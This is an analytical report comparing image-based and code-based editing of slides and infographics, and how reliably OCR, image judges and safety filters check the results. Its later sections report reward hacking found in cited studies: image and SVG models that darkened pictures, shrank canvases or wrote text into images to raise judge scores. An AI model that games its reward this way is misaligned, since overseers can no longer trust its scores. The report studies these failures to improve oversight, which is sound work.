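Code was far better at swapping blocks, probably because the source identifies each block as a unit that the model can move. Misplaced blocks accounted for 79% of GPT-Image-2's failures on this task. Drawing numbered boxes around the blocks to be swapped raised its success rate only from 25.5% to 32.9%. GPT-Image-2 therefore struggled mainly with making the swap, even when the blocks were marked. It did better than code at lengthening text and reshaping the canvas.

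The gap between "request done" and "both" is the share of edits that made the requested change but also damaged something else. When asked to lengthen text, GPT-Image-2 did so in 99.0% of cases, but in 13.1% of all cases it also damaged something else. In one failed edit, the text on a "Bulk pricing" card grew as requested, but the "Site delivery" card next to it disappeared. In another, the model expanded a caption correctly but turned a label elsewhere from black to white. Averaged over the four tasks, 20% of the GPT-Image-2 edits that carried out the request damaged something else, compared with 22% for code. With either method, if a reviewer checked only the requested change, about one in five of the infographics they approved would be damaged.

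These rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday edits, because the instructions were chosen to disturb the layout. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the code editors had an advantage in the comparison because they could see the source. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote the best code edits, and the reported checks against human verdicts covered only image models. The benchmark did not include GPT-Image-2.5.

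### Why code can cause more damage

The best code-based editor preserved unedited content less often than GPT-Image-2 on all four tasks. This weakens any argument for code that assumes an edit leaves everything else unchanged. For HTML, the language model rewrote the whole document, so it could drop or alter content it hadn't been asked to change, as an image model can when it repaints a page.

Most of the difference came from the PowerPoint files. On HTML alone, the code editor succeeded on 69.5% of edits and GPT-Image-2 on 61.8%. The code editor preserved the rest of the infographic about as often as GPT-Image-2 when inserting elements (80.9% against 80.3%), but it still did worse when lengthening text (79.6% against 86.3%) and reshaping the canvas (53.4% against 64.6%). On PowerPoint, the code editor succeeded on only 30.1% of edits. GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 62.5%, about the same as on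 HTML, so the PowerPoint infographics were probably no harder to edit as images than the HTML ones.

A likely reason is how PowerPoint stores positions. Jang and colleagues explain that the file gives each shape a fixed distance from the corner of the slide. When a text box grows, the other shapes stay where they are unless the model calculates new positions for them. With HTML, a browser can do much of that calculation. The structured format and the tools the AI uses to edit it therefore both matter a good deal.

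Structured code helps oversight because software can list much of the damage from an edit, even when there is more of it than in an image. A structural diff would show the missing card as a removed part and the white label as a changed colour. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) applied this approach to 183 editing tasks on 28 PowerPoint presentations. People labelled which shapes had to change, which could change in certain ways and which had to stay the same. Fixed rules then compared the files before and after each edit. Depending on the system, 84.7% to 98.9% of correctly targeted slides had no damage to the other shapes. These figures can't be compared with the infographic results, because the tasks differ and the rules check stored properties instead of the rendered page.

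Kim and colleagues also used diffs to repair edits. After each step, their system lists what changed, and a language model checks the list against the instruction. If the model finds a mistake, the system tries again, first restoring the earlier version if the edit itself was wrong. On the 57 tasks where this check led to a retry, 97.7% of slides were undamaged, compared with 93.0% without the check. With an image, a system could restore the previous file, but it would first need another way to detect the damage.

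A diff of the source also doesn't show layout faults, such as the overflowing text on Willison's poster. Kim and colleagues audited 3,149 edited slides from their own system and found new visual defects on 3.7%. A script can catch some overlaps, because a browser can report the rectangle each part occupies. Yang and colleagues analysed the types of failure only for GPT-Image-2, so it is unclear how much of the damage from code editing would have appeared in a structural diff.

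### Damage over repeated edits

Yang and colleagues made only one edit per task, but a slide may go through many. If GPT-Image-2 preserves the rest of the page 86.7% of the time when it lengthens text, and the edits are independent, the chance that five such edits all leave the rest intact is 0.867⁵, or about 49%. For the code editor on HTML, the chance is 0.796⁵, or about 32%. The HTML would be damaged more often, but the reviewer would have five diffs to help find the damage.

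Images can also deteriorate gradually. *I2E* (2026) models this by treating each edit as adding a small error, ε, to areas that should have stayed the same. After N edits, the drift from the original image x₀ is

$$x_N - x_0 \approx \sum_{t=1}^{N} \varepsilon_t$$

*I2E* then claims that the expected drift is at least the sum of the individual errors' sizes. That sum is actually an upper limit, because errors can partly cancel. The drift typically grows with the square root of N if the errors are random and independent, and in proportion to N if they all push in the same direction, such as towards a yellow tint.

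In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) applied ten edits in a row to each of 252 photographs. An image judge scored the results from 1 to 5 on how well they preserved content that the instructions hadn't asked to change. The open model FLUX.2 Klein scored 3.03, and a version of it trained on its own earlier outputs scored 3.85. In other sequences, the original FLUX.2 Klein's pictures lost detail and shifted in colour even though most of the instructions were to "keep the image as is". *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) found that quality collapsed over repeated edits in several modern editors. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) found that all the models it tested preserved backgrounds less well over several edits than over one.

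When Dorfman and colleagues let the model see the original photograph at every step, the preservation score rose to 4.08, but the model began to undo earlier edits. A stool it had painted yellow in the third edit was blue again by the sixth. The equivalent on the results slide would be a corrected revenue figure returning to its old value during an unrelated edit. A reviewer who compared the new slide only with the original might think the figure had never changed.

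Pixel measurements can also hide the drift. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that, with several editors, a pixel-similarity score for the unedited areas rose steadily over successive edits even as those areas became less faithful to the original. The paper suggests that repeated repainting moves the picture towards textures the model tends to produce, so each further edit changes the background less and the score rises.

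Dorfman and colleagues found that existing models could maintain quality over a series of edits when each edit replaced the subject and background, since little had to carry over from one version to the next. Slides are harder because most of their content has to stay the same. The tests used photographs and a fairly small model, so they don't give an error rate for slides made with the best current image models. Willison found that those models could keep details intact over several rounds of editing.

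Repeated AI editing can damage text files too. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked language models to edit documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit. After 20 steps, the best three models of spring 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, although most of the models handled Python code without loss. In a smaller test, the best image editors ended with similarity scores of 28% to 30%, but that test used six photographs and a pixel-based score, so its result isn't comparable with the one for text.

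Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the score loss on text documents to a few large failures, each a single round in which the score fell by at least ten points. A failure that large would usually produce a long diff, which should prompt a reviewer to look closely. But the strongest models more often altered content than deleted it, so checking that every row was still there would miss much of the damage.

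## How well can software check a finished image?

An organization that generates thousands of slides will want software to check them, because nobody has time to reread every image after every edit. The script that compares the HTML results slide with its spreadsheet can still be wrong if the programmer made a mistake or the spreadsheet is out of date, but it can't misread the 4.3, because the HTML stores the number as text.

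Software has to read an image's content before comparing it with the data, and each step adds errors. OCR can read the printed text, while chart extraction estimates the values that bars and lines represent. An image judge combines both steps by answering a question such as "Does the slide show East's revenue as 4.3?"

A slide that shows 4.8 instead of the correct 4.3 passes the check if the software misreads the number as 4.3. Random misreadings seldom cause this, because they would have to produce exactly the correct number. Software biased toward reading the expected number can cause it much more often.

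### OCR that corrects the text

Conventional OCR programs mostly recognize the shapes of characters. Many newer ones are vision-language models, which also use what they have learned about likely words. This helps with faint print but makes them unreliable for finding spelling mistakes. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested one such model, DeepSeek-OCR, on text with deliberately damaged words. The model read "ayreadl" as "already", and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Someone using it to check the labels in a generated image could get a transcript with no misspellings even though the image contains them.

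DeepSeek-OCR did much worse when the text was meaningless and gave it no context to guess from. On passages of 600 to 700 tokens, its precision was 64% at the base setting and 27% at the smallest. On passages of 1,500 to 1,600 tokens, the figures were 58% and 2%. Part numbers and account codes also give a model little to guess from, though they may be easier to read than long strings of random letters.

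*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) describes a way to detect silent correction in Ancient Greek text. The researchers alter the text before turning it into an image, so the altered version is the right answer. One test changes the order of the words, and the other changes characters within words. A system that reads the page will reproduce the changes, while one that relies on its knowledge of Greek will "repair" them and score worse. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) notes that existing document-reading benchmarks were not designed to test for silent correction, so a high score on them doesn't rule it out.

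The corrections are also inconsistent. In a study of historical Uruguayan documents, *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" uncorrected. DocTR, a conventional OCR program, did not appear to correct spelling, but it made recognition errors, so an overseer who switches between the two types of program exchanges one kind of error for another.

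Some evidence suggests that the choice of OCR program matters less for generated images. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) scored the same models' images with PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR and got consistent error rates, and most of the generated characters were clear. This supports using OCR to compare image models, but it is weaker support for using OCR to approve a particular slide. Average error rates can match even when the programs miss individual errors, and both programs may correct the same error as they read it.

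### Reading values from charts

Reading a chart is harder than reading text because some of its values exist only as lengths, positions or colours. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking AI-written descriptions of charts, using 16 descriptions that covered 13 chart types and contained 938 points to verify. In one approach, an image judge assessed the description directly against the chart. In the other, a model extracted a data table from the chart, and a language model then wrote code to test the description against the table. The researchers tried each approach on whole descriptions and on descriptions split into separate claims.

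Judging the whole description directly worked best, with an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.91. This method found 88% of the real errors (its recall), which implies that about 94% of the errors it reported were real (its precision). Extracting a table and using code to check separate claims found only 73% of the real errors.

The code-based approach sometimes failed because the extracted table was wrong, or because the code ran but tested the wrong thing, such as confirming that points formed a cluster when only one point lay in the region. Splitting up the description could also lose information. If "significantly increase" became "increases", the code could no longer detect that the description had exaggerated a small rise.

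These results don't count against the exact test on the HTML slide, because there a programmer writes the comparison once and the script reads the real numbers from the file and the spreadsheet. In *ChartFI*, the code had only a model's estimate of the data, and a language model wrote new code for each description. The *ChartFI* results do show that a table extracted from a finished chart is no substitute for the original. They are less useful for ranking the methods precisely, because they cover only 16 descriptions.

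Wang and colleagues also used their judge to score how accurately models describe charts. GPT-5.4 got 95% of its statements right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 87%, and the open model Llama 4 Scout got 73%.

### Judges with specific questions

Software often judges images well when it is given specific criteria. In *INFOEDIT*, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged edits using a set of criteria for each type of edit. To test it, Yang and colleagues had three experts assess 800 edits from each of three image models, and took the majority view as correct. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority view on 92.0% of GPT-Image-2's edits, 93.4% of Nano Banana 2's and 98.1% of HunyuanImage-3.0's.

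The judge's highest rate of agreement with the experts, on HunyuanImage-3.0, is the least impressive because the judge passed only 3.2% of that model's edits. A program that rejected every edit would have agreed with the experts nearly as often. GPT-Image-2 is a harder test because its edits were more evenly divided between successes and failures. On those edits, the experts agreed with one another 94.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with them almost as often. The judge's agreement with the experts fell from 94.3% on easy edits to 89.0% on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well when it replaced Gemini as the judge, at 91.4% overall.

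The share of approved edits that were bad is the more useful figure for an overseer. The experts disagreed with 8.7% of the judge's approvals of GPT-Image-2 edits and 6.9% of its rejections. The judge approved about 62% of these edits, so it must have caught roughly 87% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected about 4% of the good ones.

The choice of judge mattered more in *IGENBENCH*. Tang and colleagues compared twelve vision-language models' answers to yes/no questions about infographics with human answers to the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the human scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. No other model exceeded 0.8. GLM-4.5V reached 0.75, GPT-5-mini 0.70, and some were below 0.5.

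Even a correlation of 0.90 can hide many wrong answers, because the researchers compared the judge's average score with the human average on repeated samples of 25 items. If the judge is too harsh on one item and too lenient on another, the two mistakes cancel out. Judges can also rank image models in nearly the same order while disagreeing about how good they are. On a smaller set of infographics, Nano Banana got 42% of questions right according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53% according to GPT-5-mini and 63% according to GLM-4.5V.

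Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also depended on the type of question. It disagreed with people on 2.5% of questions about titles, 2.5% of questions about whether the data were complete, and none of the questions about order. It disagreed on 12.1% of questions about whether sizes and positions matched the numbers, mostly because it missed errors. A model like this would be more reliable for checking that all four regions appear on a results slide than for checking that their bars are the right lengths.

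### Finding an error without a hint

An overseer often doesn't know which part of a document is wrong. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, using 31 scientific papers in which human reviewers had found a contradiction between a figure and the text. In one paper, the third of three setups handles text according to the caption, but its input in the diagram is a photograph. The researchers gave six vision-language models the pages of each paper and asked for a thorough, critical review. The prompt did not mention an error or name a figure, though in half of the reviews the researchers had drawn a border around the flawed figure or an unrelated one.

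A review can discuss a figure fluently without comparing it with the text. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but two grading models accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. Mentioning the figure was also weak evidence of suspicion. Where the researchers could pair a flawed figure or table with a similar one nearby, reviews mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and its neighbour 53.6%.

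The 3.3% is probably too high. Two of the researchers reread 100 reviews without knowing the grades, and both confirmed only ten of the 19 accepted reviews on which they could reach a decision. Ten of the 47 accepted reviews also came from one paper, and it is debatable whether its figure contradicts the text.

The researchers then ran 186 reviews under each of several conditions to see what would help.

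| What the models received | Accepted as finding the contradiction |
|---|---|
| The paper's text, without the drawings | 2.2% |
| The full paper | 4.3% |
| The full paper and an instruction to look for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The full paper and the name of the flawed figure | 20.4% |
| The full paper, the figure's name and the instruction | 17.2% |
| Three figures that the model had chosen as most central | 4.8% |

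Naming the flawed figure in the prompt made a large difference, even though the prompt didn't say anything was wrong with it. The instruction to look for contradictions had no clear effect, whether or not the figure was named. Letting the model choose what to check didn't help either, partly because its three choices included the flawed figure only 34% of the time. Choosing figures by how likely they were to contain an error might work better, but the researchers didn't test this. No human checked the grades in this part of the study, so the comparison assumes that the graders were about equally lenient in every condition.

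In 20 of the papers, the evidence for the contradiction was only in the drawn parts of a figure, such as the path of an arrow or the height of a bar. None of the 120 text-only reviews of these papers found the contradiction. When the full pages were provided, 1.7% of reviews did, and naming the figure raised this to 15.8%. Checking only the words extracted from a figure would miss this kind of error.

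Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 16.1% to 45.2% when it had the figure's name, while GPT-5 nano found nothing with or without it. All six models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which the researchers used to double-check the grading, so the best current models would probably find more.

These low rates are compatible with the 92% agreement in *INFOEDIT*. Agreement counts every correct verdict, including those on good edits, whereas the 3.3% counts only detections in papers that all had a documented flaw. The tasks also differed. The *INFOEDIT* judge compared two versions of one page against a short list of criteria, while the reviewers had to find one conflict in a paper that was typically 17 pages long.

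An overseer can make checking generated slides more like the easier task by using software to turn each of the twelve figures in the spreadsheet into a question for a judge, so that the judge doesn't have to decide what to check. These questions cover only what their author thought to include, so they would miss an invented fifth region unless someone had added a question about extra rows, whereas a script can list every row in the HTML file.

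### Seeing what should be there

A model can still answer a specific question wrongly if the picture shows something unusual. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from each of 452 photographed objects, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They then named the part and asked models whether it was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

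Nine vision-language models released in 2026 answered correctly for 40% to 70% of the edited photographs and 94% to 100% of the originals. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on the edited photographs at 70%, followed by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash at 60% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%. Human annotators answered correctly 98% of the time. The researchers had redone 21 edits that the annotators found unclear or unconvincing, which raised the human score slightly but not enough to explain the gap.

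The models also tended to miss the same parts. All nine failed on 73 of the photographs. If their mistakes had been independent, their individual error rates would predict fewer than one such photograph. Checking an image with several models is therefore much less useful than their separate scores suggest.

Evidence from another tool helped only partly. The researchers gave each model a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. The report helped more when it came after the model's first answer than when it came before the question, but the later prompt also asked the model to reconsider. Even then, 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model. Real detectors would not have been much help, because the three the researchers tried were poor at telling the edited photographs from the originals.

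Some of the missing information may be present in the model's internal activations. A simple classifier trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations separated edited from original photographs better than the model's own answers did. But the classifier may have learned to recognize traces of the editing tool, so this result doesn't show that the model had detected the missing part.

Results slides are very different from photographs of bicycles. A bicycle almost always has a handlebar, but a slide need not include a West region. Tang and colleagues' judge was also good at noticing missing data. The risk is probably greater where the rest of the slide strongly suggests a particular value. If four regional figures add up to the printed total only when the fourth is 0.7, a judge might read a painted 0.9 as 0.7, much as DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already".

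One precaution is to have the software transcribe each printed number without seeing the spreadsheet, then have a script compare the transcribed numbers with the spreadsheet. Most misreadings would then cause false alarms instead of missed errors. This wouldn't work as well for bar lengths and other values without printed labels, where the *ChartFI* results favour a direct judge.

### What a filter lets through

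The share of bad images among those a judge approves depends on how many bad images it receives. Let b be the share of images with an error, c the share of bad images that the judge catches and f the share of good images that it wrongly rejects. Then

$$\text{share of approved images that are bad} = \frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

In *IGENBENCH*, 51% of Nano Banana Pro's infographics had at least one error. Suppose a software judge rejects 80% of the bad infographics and 5% of the good ones. Out of 2,000 infographics, 1,020 would be bad and 980 good. The judge would reject 816 of the bad ones and approve the other 204, along with 931 of the good ones. Of the 1,135 approved infographics, 18% would contain an error.

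The filter cuts the error rate from 51%, but 18% of the infographics it approves are still wrong. The assumed rates are close to measured ones. With the 87% and 4% worked out above for the *INFOEDIT* judge, about 12% of approved infographics would be wrong, though that judge was checking edits and might perform differently on new infographics. To get the share down to 1% while still rejecting 5% of good images, a judge would have to catch about 99.1% of the bad ones.

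If the image model regenerates each rejected image until it passes, 18% of the approved set will still be bad, because the new images go through the same filter with the same odds. A developer who uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward would also reward the errors the judge misses.

A second judge would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two such judges with the illustrative rates would catch 96% of the bad images, and the share of bad images among those both approved would fall to 4.4%. If both judges missed exactly the same errors, the second would add nothing, and the results of *MissingBench-Verified* suggest that this overlap can be large. A better image model helps with any judge. If only 10% of the images were bad, about 2.3% of those approved by the single illustrative judge would be wrong.

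### Filters for harmful images

Image companies already run judges on a large scale, mainly to block harmful content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, describes several layers of checks. A language model first refuses requests that break the company's policies. A vision-language model trained on those policies then checks the text and images going into the image model. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks anything it classifies as a violation.

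OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the more precise version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. The unsafe share was 1.41% for the other version, Flare, and 1.64% for the previous product, ChatGPT Images 2.0. The differences between these unsafe shares were not statistically significant.

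These percentages include requests that the earlier layers stopped and prompts that the image model answered with something harmless, so they don't measure the error rate of the check on finished images. If every blocked request would have produced an unsafe image, roughly 5% of unsafe attempts got past the whole system (1.09 out of 22.99). The same calculation gives 0.6% for sexual content and 22% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Some blocked requests may have been harmless, in which case the true shares would be higher.

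Some of the categories were also small. None of the extremist prompts got an unsafe image through, but the published percentages are consistent with as few as 39 prompts in that category. An automated system assigned the labels, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may be wrong. If that system has the same weaknesses as the safety filter, it will count some unsafe images as safe. The company's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so these figures describe an earlier product.

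The filter looks for policy violations, so a results slide with the wrong revenue figure could pass even when the filter works as intended. It needs to read text in images because a user could ask for dangerous instructions as a picture. OpenAI tested its image models on biology and cybersecurity questions by having them write their working and final answer in an image. Neither version reached the company's "High" threshold for either kind of risk, but OpenAI applies the biological safeguards for that level as a precaution. If the answer arrived as SVG with real text, an ordinary text filter could read the words, though the company would still need to check the drawing.

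OpenAI also tested its filter for biological risks on a set of images made for that purpose. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters but gives no figures, so outsiders can't estimate how much dangerous biological content the filter would miss.

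## What happens when training rewards depend on judging images?

When a developer uses an image judge to reward an image model during training, and not only to filter its output, the model can learn to make more of the slides that the judge wrongly approves.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and software gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

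For the HTML results slide, a script can compute a reward exactly, for example as the share of the twelve cells that match the spreadsheet. For the image version, OCR or a judge has to estimate that share. The estimated reward for an image x is

$$R(x) = Q(x) + e(x)$$

where Q is the quality the developer wants and e is the scorer's error. The algorithm raises R and can't tell which of the two terms went up. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of attempts, but if a judge consistently scores dark pictures too highly, the model can earn more by darkening its pictures. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving its output. An exact reward has no reading error, though a developer can still measure the wrong thing exactly.

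### Scoring code and scoring pixels

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained models to redraw pictures as SVG. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model receives a target picture and writes 64 different SVG files for it.
2. A fixed renderer, CairoSVG, draws each file.
3. A program compares each drawing with the target, both pixel by pixel and with DreamSim, a neural network that estimates how alike two pictures look.
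4. A test on the code itself lowers the reward if the file is too long.
5. The program adds up the weighted scores, and the training algorithm makes the files that beat the average of the 64 more likely.

The researchers had already trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1.7 million pairs of pictures and SVG files, without showing it the images its own code produced. After 500 rounds of the new training, its pixel error on a set of difficult drawings fell from 8.60 to 4.01. On average, its files had been about 2,800 tokens longer than the originals, and afterward they were about 250 tokens longer.

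The reward reduces the comparison to one number, which doesn't show the model where a drawing went wrong. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) addresses this by showing the model its unfinished drawing as it writes the code.

An image model has no code to test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained one to put text on signs:

1. The model receives a prompt for a sign with certain words on it, such as "Open late".
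2. It paints a group of images, with extra random noise at each step so that they differ.
3. OCR software reads the text in each image.
4. A program counts the single-character edits needed to turn that text into the requested words.
5. The training algorithm makes the images that beat the group's average more likely.

The reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{characters requested}},\ 0\right)$$

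"Open late" has nine characters including the space, so one wrong letter gives a reward of 8/9, or about 0.89. The arithmetic is exact, but it uses whatever text the OCR software returns, even if the software has misread the image.

Training on 20,000 prompts raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, from 59% to 92% on 1,000 test prompts. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later method, AWM, that matched these results 8 to 24 times faster and reached 95% with longer training. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) used only an OCR reward to raise the accuracy of two fast image generators, the first from 35% to 85% and the second from 49% to 89%. Some general quality scores rose and others fell, including one that dropped from 0.58 to 0.35 for the second generator.

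Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with the same formula they used as the reward. So if the OCR software reads a malformed letter as the correct one, the mistake raises both the reward in training and the reported accuracy.

### When OCR rewards malformed letters

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TextPecker* that OCR programs and vision-language models often read the intended word despite missing or extra strokes, much as DeepSeek-OCR did with misspellings. These judges also skip some badly blurred text. In both cases the image model gets too high a reward, so training does little to correct its lettering.

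Their remedy is a reader that marks malformed characters. They trained it on about 1.4 million text samples, some from generated images that people had labelled and the rest synthetic. Half of the new reward depends on whether the words are correct, and the other half is a score for the shapes of the letters:

$$S_Q = \max\left(1 - 5 \times \frac{\text{malformed characters}}{\text{all characters}},\ 0\right)$$

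One malformed letter in a 20-character label lowers this score to 0.75, whereas a plain OCR reward might still give the label a perfect score. The factor of five makes rare faults matter in training.

The new reward improved Chinese text from Qwen-Image, which was already good at lettering, by 8.7% for wording and 4% for letter shapes. FLUX, a weaker model, improved by 38.3% and 31.6%, and did substantially better than it had with an OCR reward. But Zhu and colleagues measured these gains with the same reader they had used for the training reward. Some of the measured improvement could come from faults that this reader misses, so ratings by people or a separate reader would be stronger evidence.

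### What over-optimised images look like

Faults in whole pictures can be easier to see. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev against reward models, which give each picture a single score. With HPSv2, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed after about 160 training steps and the colours became harshly oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark while their scores rose.

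Other automated quality scores may not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues checked the HPSv2-trained model with three scores not used in training, and it beat the original on all three. But its score for following prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8 out of 100.

A person would notice the harsh colours in the pictures, but a similar problem on a results slide could be much harder to see. If a judge tends to read a smudged digit as the expected number, training could reward smudged digits. These experiments used signs, objects and illustrated scenes, so they don't show how often that would happen with charts.

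### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

One remedy is to subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from where it started:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here 𝔼[R] is the average reward, and π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to possible outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart those probabilities are, and β sets the size of the penalty.

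Liu and colleagues trained versions with and without it to render text on signs and to show the right number, colour and position of objects. They then used separate prompts to measure general image quality and estimated human preference.

| Task and training | Task accuracy | Image quality | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% text, 63% objects | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
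| Text, with penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Objects, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects, with penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The penalty preserved almost all of the original image quality and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. When the reward was an estimate of human preference, removing the penalty didn't lower the quality scores, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points produced nearly identical images.

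Training takes longer with the penalty, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts. The penalty also can't correct a fault already in the starting model. If that model often generates malformed letters that OCR accepts, it can keep generating them without drifting.

### Several judges and pairwise comparison

Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. One added the HPSv2 score to a score from CLIP, a model that estimates how well a picture matches a text. In the other, a judge saw two pictures at a time and picked the better one. Each picture's reward was its win rate, the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group.

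| Reward | Following prompts (out of 100) | Text in images (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 32.2 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 31.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP added together | 61.8 | 33.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 34.4 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | not reported |
| Pairwise judge | 69.5 | 47.1 |

Adding CLIP made up for the loss from HPSv2 and reduced the oversaturation, but did not eliminate it. Training with the pairwise judge worked much better and produced images without the harsh colours or the darkening. The scores in the table come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of a sample.

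Wang and colleagues trace the hacking to the way their algorithm scales rewards. It gives each image i an advantage, which determines how strongly training favours it:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose four pictures score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13. The best one gets an advantage of 1.34, the same as if the scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4. A trivial difference therefore influences training as much as a large one, even though it is more likely to be the judge's error.

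That explanation is incomplete, because the algorithm scales win rates in the same way. The same four pictures have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best again gets an advantage of 1.34. Win rates may help more by limiting outliers. In a group of eight, a picture that exploits a flaw and scores far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.6. With win rates and no ties, the limit is about 1.5.

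The choice of judge also mattered. Turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates greatly reduced the darkening but raised the prompt-following score by only 0.7 points. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to a judge that compares pictures directly.

Random mistakes did little harm. The model still scored 67.9 when the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random. Consistent mistakes are a greater concern, because a model can learn to exploit them. Pairwise judging also took longer, at 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight.

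### Reward hacking in code

Models can hack rewards for code too. Rodriguez and colleagues describe three cases, two of which exploited rewards that a program computed exactly.

In one case, the model declared a drawing area of one unit by one unit. The training software rendered the drawing at that size and shrank the target image to match. Both pictures lost almost all their detail, so they looked nearly identical and the reward was high. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the target's size.

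In another case, the model wrote shorter and shorter files until its output became unusable. The length reward reached its maximum at half the length of the original file and didn't discourage the model from making files even shorter. Giving that reward a small weight early in training solved the problem.

In the last case, the model had to draw from a written description, with no target picture. CLIP scored how well the drawing matched the description, and the model learned to write the description across the picture as SVG text. The researchers had the software delete such text before rendering and added a vision-language model as a second judge.

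This fix works because SVG marks text as text, but it is harder to apply when the image is supposed to contain text. On a results slide, for example, the software would have to distinguish the requested labels from words the model added to get a higher score from the judge.

Rodriguez and colleagues left out the drift penalty because it slowed learning and helped little. They suggest that SVG's strict syntax and the strong rewards already limit what the model can usefully write. Their three cases show that those limits were not enough on their own, although each fix was a small change to the training software.

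### Code that only looks right

A reward for visual match doesn't depend on how the code produces the picture. One HTML version of the results slide might use a real table with a named cell for each figure, while another places each digit at fixed coordinates with nothing to connect it to its row. If both look the same in the browser, they earn the same visual reward. A file containing only an embedded image of the slide would earn it too, and would bring back all the problems of a raster image.

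*A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents this split across 150 systems, most of which turn pictures of websites and apps into code. In one comparison it cites, the model that matched the pictures most closely also wrote the least maintainable code, and 37.7% of the relevant tokens were arbitrary. These are presumably one-off values, such as a margin of 13 pixels, where a programmer would use a shared setting. Changing the margin throughout such a page would mean finding every copy.

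Pages that look right may also not work. Zhang and colleagues cite generated pages that scored 0.71 to 0.79 out of 1 for visual similarity but handled only 20% to 52% of user interactions correctly. They treat such figures as illustrations from single studies. The figures show that a visual score is a poor substitute for testing the code. They are not evidence that visual rewards caused the poor code, since a model can write badly structured code without being trained on such rewards.

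According to the survey, reward hacking is the central obstacle to reinforcement learning in this field. One remedy gives no reward to code that fails to render, which raised the share of valid pages from about 40% to 80%. Another, WebRenderBench, compares the positions, colours and text of elements on the rendered page and lowers the score if a list item is missing. The comparison takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, it ignores HTML tag names by design, so a real table and a set of loose text boxes would score the same if they looked the same.

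NVIDIA's system runs similar checks when in use. According to *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), it tests a web page for faults such as overlapping or missing parts, has a vision-language model review the page, and then repairs the part responsible. When its image model makes a picture directly, the system generates up to four candidates and a judge picks one. The fixed checks cover rendering and interaction, so a page could pass them even if its figures were in loose text boxes.

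To reward good structure, a developer has to test for it separately. For the results slide, a script could check that the file has one table with twelve named cells, and that each cell gives the address of its figure in the spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting maintainability alongside visual match and never training on pixel match alone. Rewards for structure need careful design, because the length reward behind the shrinking SVG files was also meant to encourage cleaner code.

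## What can be hidden in an image, and what in its source file?

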